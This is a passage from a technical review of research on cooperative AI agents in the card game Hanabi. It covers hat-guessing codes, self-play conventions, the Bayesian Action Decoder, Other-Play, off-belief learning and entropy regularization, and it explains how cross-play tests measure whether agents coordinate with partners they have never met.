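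In an early trial, Bard and colleagues paired SmartBot with programs they had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from the score. SmartBot crashed in every game because its partners made moves that its code assumes nobody will make. Simple fixes got the games running again, but the teams scored zero. Bard and colleagues did not test other hand-written programs with unfamiliar partners, and assumed that those would do equally badly.

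The harm depends on how much weight the program gives its model. In the earlier example of Alice's red card, she was only 79% confident because she allowed a probability of 0.1 that Bob would point out a red card she couldn't play. If she had set that probability to zero, a single careless hint from Bob would have made her certain of something false. Osawa's program likewise treats a mismatch as impossible when it rules out a hand that doesn't match its partner's move. Goodman's cap on the evidence from any one move guards against this kind of error, since one odd move can't permanently rule out a policy.

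### Nested beliefs in a learning program

The programs described so far predict a partner's move from the partner's policy. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2021) instead gives a learning program an estimate of what its partner believes. It adds beliefs at two levels to Rainbow, a general-purpose reinforcement learning method.

The lower level covers the player's own cards. If Alice knows that a card is red, and the only red cards she can't account for are two 3s, two 4s and the 5, the chance that it is a 3 is 2/5. The higher level is Alice's estimate of what Bob believes about his cards. She can see his hand, but his beliefs also depend on her hand, which he can see and she can't. The program therefore assumes that Alice holds her most likely hand and calculates Bob's probabilities from that. Averaging over many possible hands would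 be more faithful, but small samples gave noisy estimates and low scores, and the running time grew with the number of samples.

Fuchs and colleagues used the estimate of Bob's beliefs to reward good hints during training. The program measures how far Bob's estimated belief about each of his cards is from the true card, before and after the move. The bonus is the total reduction in distance. They set its weight at 2, and scores fell sharply when the weight went above 10. They suspect that programs with a very large bonus spend all their tokens describing hands and neglect the stacks.

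| Program | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| With beliefs about own cards | 21.55 | 19.78 | 17.40 | 18.87 |
| With beliefs about the partner's beliefs as well | 21.43 | 19.76 | 19.13 | 18.49 |

These are average scores over 1,000 games in which each program played with copies of itself. Both kinds of belief program usually beat Rainbow, by more than three points with five players. Adding the higher level raised the score by 1.7 points in four-player games, but otherwise made little difference or lowered it by a few tenths. Fuchs and colleagues report that nested beliefs alone did not improve on Rainbow, and that the gain appeared once they added the hint bonus. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that rewarding informative hints helps than that reasoning about beliefs while playing does.

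The program has first-order theory of mind in the sense used here, since it represents what another player believes. But it estimates Bob's beliefs using only the literal content of hints and the cards in view. It does not infer why Bob made his last move, and it has no model of how he chooses his moves. Fuchs and colleagues tested it only with copies of itself, so its scores do not show whether its beliefs about an unfamiliar partner would be useful.

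### Predicting a partner who is out of sight

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes programs trained to predict partners they have never met. They play cooking and mining games in which each player sees only a small area around itself, so the partner often moves out of view. In Hanabi, by contrast, everyone sees every move and the rules fix what stays hidden, so a player never has to guess where its partner is or what it has just done.

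Their method, PIP, trains a network to predict the partner's actions and positions from the player's own observations. It predicts actions both in the next few steps and over the longer run, and positions both now and in the future. During training, the researchers compare these predictions with a log of what the partner did. During play, the program has only its own observations. The network has no separate representation of the partner's goals, despite the method's name.

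In a burrito-making game, Yang and colleagues paired each program with twelve partners it had not met in training. PIP did best in all four kitchens, though in one of them its lead was well within the margin of error. PIP combines the predictions with more varied simulated training partners. In the most open kitchen, it averaged 249.0, against 183.1 with only the predictions, 181.6 with only the more varied partners, and 163.3 with neither. The predictions therefore added about 20 points when the training partners were less varied and 67 when they were more varied. In a separate trial, 66 people each played with PIP and two rival programs, and they ranked PIP first most often.

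Yang and colleagues also ran a check that would have been useful in the 2018 Hanabi competition. They blanked out the signal that carries the finished program's predictions and left everything else in place. The program's choice of actions changed most after the partner had left its view, and its score dropped most with the partners that were out of view most often. This shows that the program used its predictions to choose its moves. The drop in score may overstate the value of the predictions, because a program that has learned to rely on a signal can do badly without it. The comparison between separately trained versions is the fairer measure.

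## High scores from codes and from conventions learned in training

A program can come close to the maximum score in Hanabi without working out what its partners intend. Its programmers can give every player the same signaling code before the game, or copies of one program can develop shared conventions during training. Either way, each player already has a way to interpret its teammates' moves.

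### A puzzle about hats

*How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox and colleagues, 2015) bases a code for five players on a puzzle. Five people each wear a red or blue hat, chosen at random. Each sees every hat except their own, and they guess their own colours aloud in turn. Random guessing would give 2.5 correct answers on average.

The group can do better by agreeing that the first person will say "blue" if she sees an odd number of blue hats and "red" otherwise. Her own guess is right only half the time, but everyone else can now work out their colour, so at least four of the five guesses are always correct. If the second person hears "blue" and sees two blue hats on the three people after him, his own hat must be blue, because the first person saw an odd number.

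The same trick works with eight colours numbered from 0 to 7. The first person adds the four numbers she sees and announces the remainder after dividing by 8. Each of the others subtracts the three of those numbers he can see, again takes the remainder after dividing by 8, and gets his own number.

A Hanabi hand is like a hat, since everyone except its owner can see it. Cox and colleagues number each hand according to what its owner should do next. The numbers 0 to 3 mean playing the first, second, third or fourth card, counting from the oldest, and 4 to 7 mean discarding the first, second, third or fourth. The number is chosen by a fixed list of priorities, starting with playing a playable 5, then the lowest playable card. If nothing is playable, the owner should discard a copy of a card already on the stacks or, failing that, the highest card that is not the last of its kind. If no card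 qualifies, the owner should discard the oldest.

The player giving the hint then needs eight different signals. A hint goes to one of four teammates and names either a number or a colour, so there are eight types of hint. Number hints to the first, second, third and fourth player on the hinter's left stand for 0 to 3, and colour hints to the same players stand for 4 to 7. All eight types are always available, because every card has both a number and a colour.

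### One hint with actual numbers

Suppose Alice is giving the hint, and Bob, Carol, Dan and Erin sit to her left in that order. Alice looks at their hands and gets the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2. The total is 6, which stands for a colour hint to the third player, so she points out Dan's red cards. Each teammate then does a subtraction.

| Player | Numbers the player can see | Calculation | Instruction |
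|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 4, 0, 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Play the first card |
| Carol | 0, 0, 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | Discard the first card |
| Dan | 0, 4, 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Play the first card |
| Erin | 0, 4, 0 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Play the third card |

If Erin's best move had been to discard her fourth card, her number would have been 7 and the total 11. The remainder is 3, so Alice would have given Erin a number hint. Erin would have subtracted 4 from 3 to get −1, which is the same as 7 modulo 8.

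Dan's instruction is unrelated to his red cards, so he plays his first card whether or not Alice pointed to it. Her hint has only eight possible values, but it gives each of four people a separate instruction because each can already see the other three people's numbers.

Bob now plays his card. Carol's instruction is to discard, but the strategy puts hinting ahead of discarding, so she gives a new hint if the team has a token, and that hint replaces Alice's. If two players hold the same playable card, both receive an instruction to play it. A player therefore follows an instruction to play only if nobody has played a card since the hint, or if one card has been played and the team has made fewer than two mistakes.

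In a million simulated games, this strategy averaged 23.00 points and never made a third mistake. Bard and colleagues, who call the program HatBot, measured 22.56. Bob can interpret Alice's hint about Dan's red cards from the list of priorities, the three hands he can see and the certainty that Alice follows the same rules, without asking why she chose that hint.

### The code that reached 24.89

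In a second strategy, Cox and colleagues use the number to identify cards. Each hint targets the card in every hand that is most likely to be playable. The players divide that card's possible identities into eight groups, and the number indicates which group it belongs to. For example, if sixteen identities remain possible and three of them are 1s that the team no longer needs, those three share a group, because the owner can discard the card in any of those cases. Six of the others get a group each, and the last seven share one. A single hint may identify the card exactly, and a second hint about it always does.

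The players must all divide the possibilities the same way, so they can use only information that everybody shares. If Alice holds the yellow 5, each teammate can see it and knows that it is not in their own hand. But Alice does not know that they know this, so nobody can use it when forming the groups. Bard and colleagues consider the bookkeeping impractical for people, but it is easy for a program. The strategy averaged 24.68 points with no misplayed cards. Players who followed the same order of priorities but cheated by looking at their own cards averaged 24.87. Cox and colleagues wondered whether any legal strategy could beat that figure.

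The programmer Jeff Wu wrote a bot called WTFWThat, which extends the second strategy to teams of two to five players. The blog post *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) explains how Wu got more signals out of the same hints. A hint can include the teammate's first card by colour, include it by number, or leave it out. All three are always possible in a hand of four, because the deck has at most three copies of any card. Each teammate therefore provides at least three signals instead of two, and four teammates provide at least twelve.

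Bard and colleagues found that WTFWThat averaged 24.89 points with five players and scored perfectly in 91.5% of games. A related code by Bruno Bouzy reached 24.92, but only by allowing hints that match no cards. With two players, WTFWThat averaged 19.45, because each hint has only one recipient. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) reports that WTFWThat still held the record for three or more players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that Ataraxos, a program that combines learning with search, has since passed WTFWThat's scores for three and four players. With five players, however, Ataraxos averaged 24.41 and played a perfect game 58% of the time.

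Walton-Rivers and colleagues left the code of Cox and colleagues out of the Essex experiment. To predict Carol's next hint in the example above, Alice's copy of Carol's program would have to add up the numbers for Bob, Dan, Erin and Alice, but Alice can't see her own hand. She could guess her number, but each of the eight guesses leads to a different type of hint. An agent that knows a partner's exact rule can therefore decode the partner's hints but can't predict them.

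### Meanings that depend on the training run

In self-play training, copies of an agent play together and can develop a code that nobody wrote. Their moves are close to random at first. If one copy happens to hint "red" before its partner plays a good card, training rewards both moves, and the copies become more likely to repeat the pattern. Over millions of games, this chance pattern can become a convention.

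*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) points out that swapping the colours of the cards leaves the game unchanged. Five colours can be arranged in 120 ways, so if a team gives each colour its own meaning, 119 other assignments of those meanings would work equally well. Foerster and colleagues found that all their best programs, like the Bayesian Action Decoder, reserved two colours to mean "play your newest card". There are ten ways to choose two colours out of five, so if each run chose its pair at random, two runs would agree one time in ten.

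Bard and colleagues tabulated which move tended to follow which in games between copies of the same program. They trained one set of programs, called ACHA, on about 20 billion turns per run. This set included the two programs described earlier. The first treated a colour hint as a signal to discard its fourth card, and the second treated it as a signal of which card to play. The first discarded its fourth card after 37% to 45% of colour hints, whichever colour its partner named, although this move made up only about a tenth of its moves overall. Paired with the second, it would discard cards that its partner was signalling it to play.

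Programs trained with Rainbow, by contrast, learned similar conventions in separate runs. They mostly gave number hints, which usually meant "play your newest card". After a hint about 1s, the partner played its newest card next 50% of the time in one run and 54% in another. After a hint about 3s, it did so 47% and 48% of the time. Bard and colleagues suspect that Rainbow's runs converge because the program remembers only the last move, which leaves room for few conventions, and because almost all its early games fail, so every run starts learning from much the same point. The agreement probably reflects the training method rather than any tendency of Hanabi players to find the same solution. Programs that play well with partners from other runs can also still do badly with outsiders. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that three-player programs trained with a method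 called IPPO averaged 24.66 with copies of themselves, 24.59 with programs from other runs and 7.18 with a bot from outside the training method.

Exploring during training also conflicts with communicating. A learning program tries random moves to discover better ones, but a random hint misleads a partner trying to learn what hints mean. The *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) deals with this by letting the partner see, during training, both the move the player made and the move it rated best. The resulting conventions can be very hard for an outsider to follow. Hu and colleagues observed that a program trained this way often plays cards it seems to know little about and still scores highly. They infer that it relies on private conventions that ignore the literal content of hints.

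### A belief that every player can compute

The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) also learns by self-play, but its designers built the interpretation of a partner's moves into the program. BAD avoids the chain of beliefs about beliefs by using a single "public belief", an estimate of the hidden cards based only on what both players know, including past moves, so Alice and Bob each compute the same estimate.

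A player who acted on the public belief alone would ignore the cards she can see in her partner's hand. So before each move, the program uses the public belief to list every hand Bob might hold, with a move for each. Alice finds Bob's actual hand on the list and makes the move assigned to it. Bob's copy of the program has made the same list, so he can rule out every hand that would have led to a different move.

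For example, suppose the list is "hint red if Bob's newest card is playable, otherwise discard", and that card has a 30% chance of being playable under the public belief. If Alice hints red, the chance rises to 100%. If she discards, it falls to zero, so Bob learns something even when she gives no hint. The calculation is the same as in the earlier example of Alice's red card, but with 1 and 0 in place of 0.9 and 0.1 because Bob knows Alice's rule exactly. The real game has too many possible hands to check, so BAD keeps a separate estimate for each card and tests its partner's list against a sample of hands (20,000 in the final games).

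David Wu, who wrote the strong hand-coded Hanabi bot FireFlower, studied some of BAD's games. He noticed that BAD nearly always warns its partner when the partner's newest card is a 5 or the last copy of a useful card. The partner therefore takes almost any other move to mean that the card is safe to discard. Wu found most of BAD's conventions sensible, but saw no reason in principle why a trained bot's conventions had to be sensible. They could, for instance, change every third turn. He also found an endgame in which a hint made the partner's belief less accurate, and the partner then discarded a useful 4.

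In two-player games, BAD averaged 23.92 points when losing a third life reduced the score to zero, and 58.6% of its games were perfect. Bard and colleagues compare this average with ACHA's 22.73 and call it "suggestive" that tracking every player's beliefs led to such an improvement. The gap in average score was smaller in a closer comparison by Foerster and colleagues, who also trained a program that received card probabilities based on the hints and visible cards but did not calculate what a partner's choice implied. When teams kept their points after losing a third life, this program averaged 23.92 and BAD averaged 24.17. The program played 47.5% of its games perfectly, compared with 58.6% for BAD. The two programs also had different kinds of neural network, so the belief calculation may not account for all of the quarter-point difference.

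### Shared keys, shared knowledge and intentions

BAD's filtering of hands and Bob's subtraction in the hat code both start from a rule that the partner is certain to follow, and both eliminate the hands for which that rule would have led to a different action. Neither requires learning the rule by watching the partner or working out the partner's goals. BAD's strong result is therefore evidence that a player benefits from interpreting its partner's choices when it already knows the partner's policy. WTFWThat's score of 24.89 shows that a team can get almost every available point this way.

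These programs do keep track of what their teammates know. The hints in Cox and colleagues' second strategy work only if all five players can reconstruct the same shared knowledge, and that strategy outscored the simpler one by 1.68 points. BAD's public belief plays a similar role. Tracking shared knowledge is part of agent modelling, but it concerns knowledge rather than intentions. It also falls short of first-order theory of mind as defined earlier, because a public belief is what an observer with only the common information would believe, and Bob may privately know more.

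Fukushima and Puphal measured how much a trained team can depend on a convention. Using the fifth program in the off-belief series, they prevented both players from playing a card immediately after the partner had marked it by colour. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, and the players made many of the blocked plays a turn or more later. When they banned plays of any card that the player knew only by its colour, the team lost 5.77 points. The programs had no chance to develop a substitute, so retraining might have recovered some of these losses.

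The same paper found that players who score lower can rely more on conventions. People on hanab.live averaged 18.52 points against 24.16 for the fifth program, but the gap between the literal and actual failure rates of their plays was larger, at 26.2 percentage points against 21.7. A team using the hat code would also show such a gap, since it succeeds with cards that look reckless on a literal reading.

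The best evidence that Hanabi involves reasoning about intentions comes from the beginners described earlier, who have no code to rely on in their first game. Bard and colleagues add that written guides for experienced players often justify a convention by asking why a teammate gave a particular hint. A player who blogs as vEnhance remembers learning the game at a summer maths camp, where the group had little strategy but already took a hint to mean that all the marked cards should be played, and used a form of the finesse. This is one person's recollection, and the campers could have picked up these habits from one another. Still, the habits are hard to explain by training or a published system, and a beginner can reach "she must want me to play this" by thinking about why a teammate would use a hint token.

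## Cross-play between separately made agents

The hat code and the conventions of trained teams work because every player already shares them. To test agents without that agreement, researchers make several separately and have them play together. Most of this work aims at zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with an independently developed partner at the first meeting.

### Reading a pairing table

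A cross-play test usually starts with several training runs of one method. The runs use the same program but different seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. Each resulting agent then plays with every other agent and with a copy of itself. If J(*i*, *j*) is the average score when agent *i* takes the first seat and agent *j* the second, the scores of S agents fill a table with S rows and S columns. The self-play score is the mean of the diagonal, and the cross-play score is the mean of all the other cells:

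SP = (1 / S) × Σ J(*i*, *i*)

XP = (1 / (S(S − 1))) × Σ J(*i*, *j*), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

Suppose four runs of the pet game described earlier have all learned to signal with the light, but runs 1 and 2 use "on" to mean dog and runs 3 and 4 use it to mean cat.

| | Bob from run 1 | Bob from run 2 | Bob from run 3 | Bob from run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice from run 1 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
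| Alice from run 2 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Alice from run 3 | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alice from run 4 | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

The self-play score is 10. Of the twelve off-diagonal cells, four are 10 and eight are −10, so the cross-play score is about −3.3. The 13.3-point gap shows how much these agents depend on a convention that varies between runs.

Agents can play badly and still have a small gap between their self-play and cross-play scores, so the gap has to be read together with the scores. Two players who move at random have no gap. In a comparison by Hu and colleagues, programs trained by k-level reasoning, in which each level learns to play well with the level below, averaged 16.97 points with copies of themselves and 17.17 with programs from other training runs.

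### Joining a team of strangers

Bard and colleagues proposed a more demanding test in 2019, as part of their ad-hoc teamwork challenge. The researcher sets aside a pool of partners that the tested agent has never met, which should have diverse strategies, either hand-written or learned. In each trial, the agent watches ten of its partner's games and then joins the team for one. The agent takes a random seat, and the researcher erases its memory before the next trial. Bard and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials with each partner, using at least 100 different sets of ten games. They also ask researchers to report how well each partner team plays without the tested agent.

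In games with three or more players, if the tested agent sits with two different strangers, the team may fail because those two misunderstand each other. Bard and colleagues therefore fill all the remaining seats with copies of one partner. This makes failures easier to interpret, but it tests only whether an agent can join a group that already agrees, not whether it can help a group of strangers settle on a common way of playing.

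Bard and colleagues also recommend a table of scores for each pairing within the pool of partners. If the partners score well with one another, they may all be using nearly the same strategy.

"The Hanabi Challenge" reports cross-play scores in two tables, one for two players and one for four. Each table covers the ten best separately trained ACHA programs but only the best Rainbow program, because the Rainbow runs had learned nearly identical strategies. Each cell is the average score over 1,000 games. In the two-player table, every agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply when two different agents played together, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner except their own copy. In the four-player table, one agent joined three copies of another, and scores again fell sharply.

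None of these programs used the ten sample games, so the tables show only how well their fixed conventions happened to match. Bard and colleagues acknowledge this and present the tables mainly to illustrate the difficulty and provide a source of diverse partners. An agent that could learn an unfamiliar partner's conventions from ten games might do much better with the same pool.

### Levers and colours

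Other-Play was an early attempt to make agents compatible through training alone. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* explains the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Because they can't tell the levers apart, the best they can do is pull one at random, which earns 0.1 points on average.

Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. If both players choose at random among the 1-point levers, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. They should both pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the others. Self-play training doesn't find this solution, because two copies that learn together can settle on the same 1-point lever and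 earn the full point. Each copy then fails with a partner from another run that settled on a different lever.

Other-Play changes what the program maximises during training:

J_OP(π) = the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a randomly chosen relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine 1-point levers and leaves the 0.9 lever alone. Pulling the third lever, for example, now earns 1/9 on average, because the relabelled partner could be pulling any of the nine. Pulling the 0.9 lever still earns 0.9. In the experiment, Other-Play programs learned to pull the 0.9 lever, and they coordinated as well with partners from other runs as with their training partners.

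In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 colour arrangements mentioned earlier. At the start of each training game, each player gets its own random rearrangement, so a card that Alice sees as red may look blue to Bob. Each player's view still follows the rules, and a colour hint still points out the matching cards. But if Alice uses "red" as a code for "play your newest card", Bob receives "red" in some games and "white" or "green" in others, so the code fails and training stops rewarding it.

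The baseline was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), described earlier. The researchers trained twelve agents in each condition, using four network designs and three seeds per design. Adding Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. When the agents instead had the extra task of predicting whether each of their own cards was playable or could be discarded, they averaged 17.65 in cross-play. The researchers suggest that this task encourages agents to act on literal information. With both additions, the cross-play average reached 22.07.

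Some programs were far less compatible than the rest. Removing the worst of the twelve programs trained with the prediction task alone raised the cross-play average from 17.65 to 21.09. One program can affect the average this much because it takes part in a sixth of the pairings.

Other-Play also requires the researcher to know the game's symmetries in advance, and shuffling colours removes only conventions that treat one colour differently from another. One Other-Play program still learned that *any* colour hint means "play your fifth card".

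### One reading of every hint

Off-belief learning, which produced the literal-content program described earlier and its three successors, goes further by fixing how a player interprets its partner's past moves. Hu and colleagues proved that separate runs of the method must, in principle, arrive at the same policy.

Ordinary self-play has no such guarantee because each player's best strategy depends on the other's. Bob's best response to a red hint depends on when Alice gives one, and Alice's best time to give one depends on how Bob will respond. In many pairs of habits, each habit is the best response to the other, and the pair a training run finds depends on chance.

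Off-belief learning breaks the circle. It starts with a fixed policy π₀, such as random play, and calculates what each hand would be likely to contain if π₀ had made all the moves so far. The new policy π₁ then chooses a move *a* after a history *h* with probability

π₁(*a* | *h*) ∝ exp(Q(*a* | *h*) / T)

Q(*a* | *h*) is the number of points the team can expect if π₀ made the past moves and both players follow π₁ from now on. T is a small constant that controls how strongly the policy favours the best moves. Working backward from the last turn shows that only one policy fits the formula. On that turn, the beliefs about the cards come from π₀, so each move has a definite value and the formula gives a definite policy. That policy determines the values on the turn before, and so on back to the first turn. Equally good moves get equal probabilities, so ties don't require an arbitrary choice.

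A full game has too many histories for this calculation, so Hu and colleagues approximated it. They first trained a network to predict a player's own hand on the assumption that π₀ had made the past moves. On each turn of a training game, the program samples a hand from this network, simulates its own move and its partner's reply as if that hand were real, and learns from the simulated result. The actual game continues separately with the actual cards.

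The table below shows average two-player scores from Hu and colleagues. Rank Bot and Color Bot both come from Other-Play training. Rank Bot is one of the five ordinary Other-Play runs and mostly signals playable cards by number. Color Bot received an extra reward for colour hints early in training.

| Method | With itself | With other runs | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 |
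| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

The off-belief programs score at most about a third of a point lower when they play with a program from another training run. Hu and colleagues attribute this gap to noise in training. In the pet game, higher levels also began to differ between runs, because some situations came up too rarely for the program to learn them reliably.

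The last two columns vary much more. Other-Play programs averaged 21.77 with one another but 4.05 with Color Bot, although Color Bot's training differed mainly in a temporary reward. The off-belief programs' scores with Color Bot rose steadily with each level, while their scores with Rank Bot peaked at level 2 and then declined. The programs seem to have moved towards colour signals, which fits Fukushima and Puphal's finding that a higher-level program in the series relies heavily on colour hints.

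### Keeping choices open during training

In 2025, a much simpler change to ordinary self-play produced equally compatible agents. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used IPPO, a standard method in which each player learns from the team's score and treats its partner as part of the environment. Like many learning methods, IPPO adds a bonus for keeping the choice of moves varied. The bonus is a weight α multiplied by the entropy of the player's choice:

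entropy = −Σ *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

Entropy is zero when the player always makes the same move and highest when all moves are equally likely. Researchers normally keep the weight on entropy small, since its main purpose is to stop a program from settling too early on one way of playing, but Forkel and colleagues raised it.

The researchers illustrate the effect with a game in which two players each choose A, B or C at the same time. The pair scores 2 if both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. Programs trained with a small bonus settle on A or on B, and two such programs from different runs score −2 whenever their choices differ. A large bonus keeps the partner's choices close to random during training. With a fully random partner, A and B are each worth (2 − 2 + 1)/3, or 1/3, while C is worth 1, so the program learns to prefer C in every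 run. After training, the researchers remove the remaining randomness by always taking the move with the highest probability.

Forkel and colleagues proved that every game of this general type has some finite weight above which training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats symmetrical options alike. The proof applies to an idealised learner that follows the exact direction of improvement and stores separate numbers for every possible history. An earlier version also covered learners that take noisy steps, as real ones do, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and now offer it as a conjecture. Hanabi programs use neural networks and noisy estimates, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but the experiments show the same pattern.

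| Players | Small bonus (α = 0.01): with itself | Small bonus: with other runs | Larger bonus (α = 0.05, or 0.08 with five players): with itself | Larger bonus: with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the larger bonus lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by nine. The cross-play score slightly exceeded the previous best, 24.30, set by a method derived from off-belief learning. With five players, a different network design narrowed the remaining gap between self-play and cross-play, scoring 23.73 and 23.59 respectively. Forkel and colleagues filled every seat with an agent from a different run, so the near-zero scores in the four- and five-player rows come from games in which no agent had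 trained with any other. These scores are not directly comparable with those from Bard and colleagues' protocol, in which only one player is new to the group.

The approach has limits. In a version of the pet game where Alice loses 3 points for removing the barrier, some settings of the bonus led every run to the best solution that doesn't rely on an arbitrary code. When she lost 8 points, no setting did. Programs adopted incompatible codes when the bonus was small, and when it was large, Bob's choices were so random that Alice could not count on him to name the pet correctly even after he had seen it, so she ended the game for 1 point instead of earning 2. Similarly, in the card game Yokai, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could barely learn to play.

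### Runs, implementations and methods

In zero-shot coordination, two teams of engineers are assumed to agree on a training method and then write their own programs. Rerunning one program with a new seed is a much weaker test, because it keeps every choice the teams might have made differently. The original Other-Play experiment also varied the network design. Runs with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly, while larger networks developed more varied strategies.

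Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this difference more systematically. They created 22 implementations of Other-Play for Yokai, all using IPPO as the underlying learning method but differing in details such as the network type, number of layers, size of the entropy bonus and learning rate schedule. They trained each implementation with eight seeds, for 176 runs in total. They discarded the eleven implementations whose agents averaged less than 5 points with themselves, because a low cross-play score is little evidence of poor coordination if the agent cannot play the game.

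Among the remaining eleven, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from other runs of the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different implementations. The 95% confidence intervals were 4.61 to 5.17 and 4.75 to 4.94, so the data rule out a large difference but not one of a few tenths of a point. Wolski and colleagues conclude that cross-play between seeds is a reasonable substitute for cross-play between implementations, which takes more resources.

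That conclusion covers one game, one learning method and one way of training for coordination. The same researchers also wrote all 22 versions, and independent teams might interpret a published description in ways those researchers did not think to vary. Implementation details can matter a great deal in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues found that programs trained with different entropy weights were compatible when both weights were high and close together, and that networks with no memory beyond their last observation needed a much larger entropy bonus than networks with memory.

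Cross-play scores that share a run are not independent. Eight runs produce 56 cross-play cells, counting both seatings, and a single bad run affects 14 of them. In one of Wolski and colleagues' implementations, three of the eight runs were clearly weaker than the others, and those three take part in 18 of the 28 possible pairs. Forkel and colleagues point out that the average over the whole table is still correct in expectation, but the usual calculation of its margin of error is not. Their remedy is to use each run in only one pairing, so that eight runs give four independent scores. Wolski and colleagues follow this rule. Forkel and colleagues did not follow it for their main Hanabi results, because a single two-player run took more than 40 hours. They used the conventional margins from four runs (five with five players), so their 0.15-point lead over the earlier record is less certain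 than the printed margins suggest, though the nine-point effect of the bonus is not in doubt.

Pairing agents trained by different methods is an even harder test. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) trained a program called R3D2 that receives the game state as text instead of a string of bits. A small language model encodes this text and a short description of each possible move, and the program combines the two to rate each move. R3D2 trains only with copies of itself, but in two-player games it scored about as well with agents from other training runs as with itself. The score of R2D2, a standard self-play program without the text, fell sharply when it was paired with other runs.

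Sudhakar and colleagues then paired agents trained by different methods. Both R2D2 and Other-Play programs scored higher with R3D2 than with an off-belief program, which they take as a sign that R3D2's policy is more flexible. But R3D2's policy stays fixed after training, so the scores may only mean that it plays more like the R2D2 and Other-Play programs than the off-belief program does. An intermediate version, which read the text but chose from the usual fixed list of moves, did better in cross-play than R2D2 and worse than R3D2. Describing the game in text was enough to change cross-play scores substantially, without any new mechanism for modelling a partner. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text helps because the descriptions of two positions that differ only in their colours differ in only a few words.

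The ranking of training methods can reverse when the partners change. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, tested each method in two-player Hanabi, first with other runs of the same method and then with 40 agents from four kinds of self-play training. Agents trained with off-belief learning averaged 23.80 with other runs of their own method, the highest score of any method, and 3.80 with the 40 self-play agents, the lowest. Other-Play agents averaged 14.94 and 13.48 in the same two tests.

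Hui and colleagues' own method, ScaPT, averaged 20.77 and 15.95. It trains one main agent with five simulated partners, which are separate decision modules in a single network, and rewards the partners for choosing different moves from one another in the same position. When the researchers removed that reward, the partners soon made the same choices, and the main agent scored lower with agents it had not trained with. ScaPT's lead over two other methods that train with varied partners was small compared with the variation between runs.

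Hui and colleagues go too far in inferring that off-belief learning lacks a real ability to coordinate with strangers, since its level 4 programs averaged 21.78 with Color Bot. The 40 outsiders also came from self-play methods that reward private codes, whereas the Other-Play paper had defined the problem as cooperation with partners who were also trained to play with strangers. But the result does show that agents can score nearly 24 in cross-play and still fail almost completely with other partners.

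### Compatibility without adaptation

High cross-play scores between training runs show that one training method reliably produces agents that work well together. Two companies that need their agents to cooperate would then only need to agree on the method, without exchanging the finished programs.

A high cross-play score does not show that agents can work out what a particular partner is like. The first level of off-belief learning draws no conclusions from its partner's choices, yet it averages 20.85 points with agents from other training runs, only 0.07 fewer than with itself. Similarly, if two programmers each wrote the hat code from the same precise instructions, their programs would play together as well as each plays with a copy of itself, without learning anything about each other.

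The higher levels of off-belief learning do interpret their partner's choices, but they assume that the partner reasons in a particular way. Another run of the same method fits this assumption closely, and the 40 outsiders evidently did not. In both off-belief and high-entropy training, the program's partner is a copy of itself, so it never meets two partners who require different responses to the same hint. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture how people adapt to each other and form new conventions during a game. The IPPO programs, which played well across runs but badly with an outside bot, show the same limit.

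Low cross-play scores are equally weak evidence that an agent cannot model others. In a single game with an unfamiliar SAD program, even a very good reasoner could use up the team's lives before working out its partner's signalling conventions.

Bard and colleagues' protocol could separate these abilities, because it gives an agent ten sample games to learn from. A useful test would compare an agent that has watched ten games by its actual partner with the same agent after it has watched ten games by a different player. If both versions score the same, the agent has learned nothing useful about its partner from the games, however high the score is.

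## Human partners and programs that stand in for them

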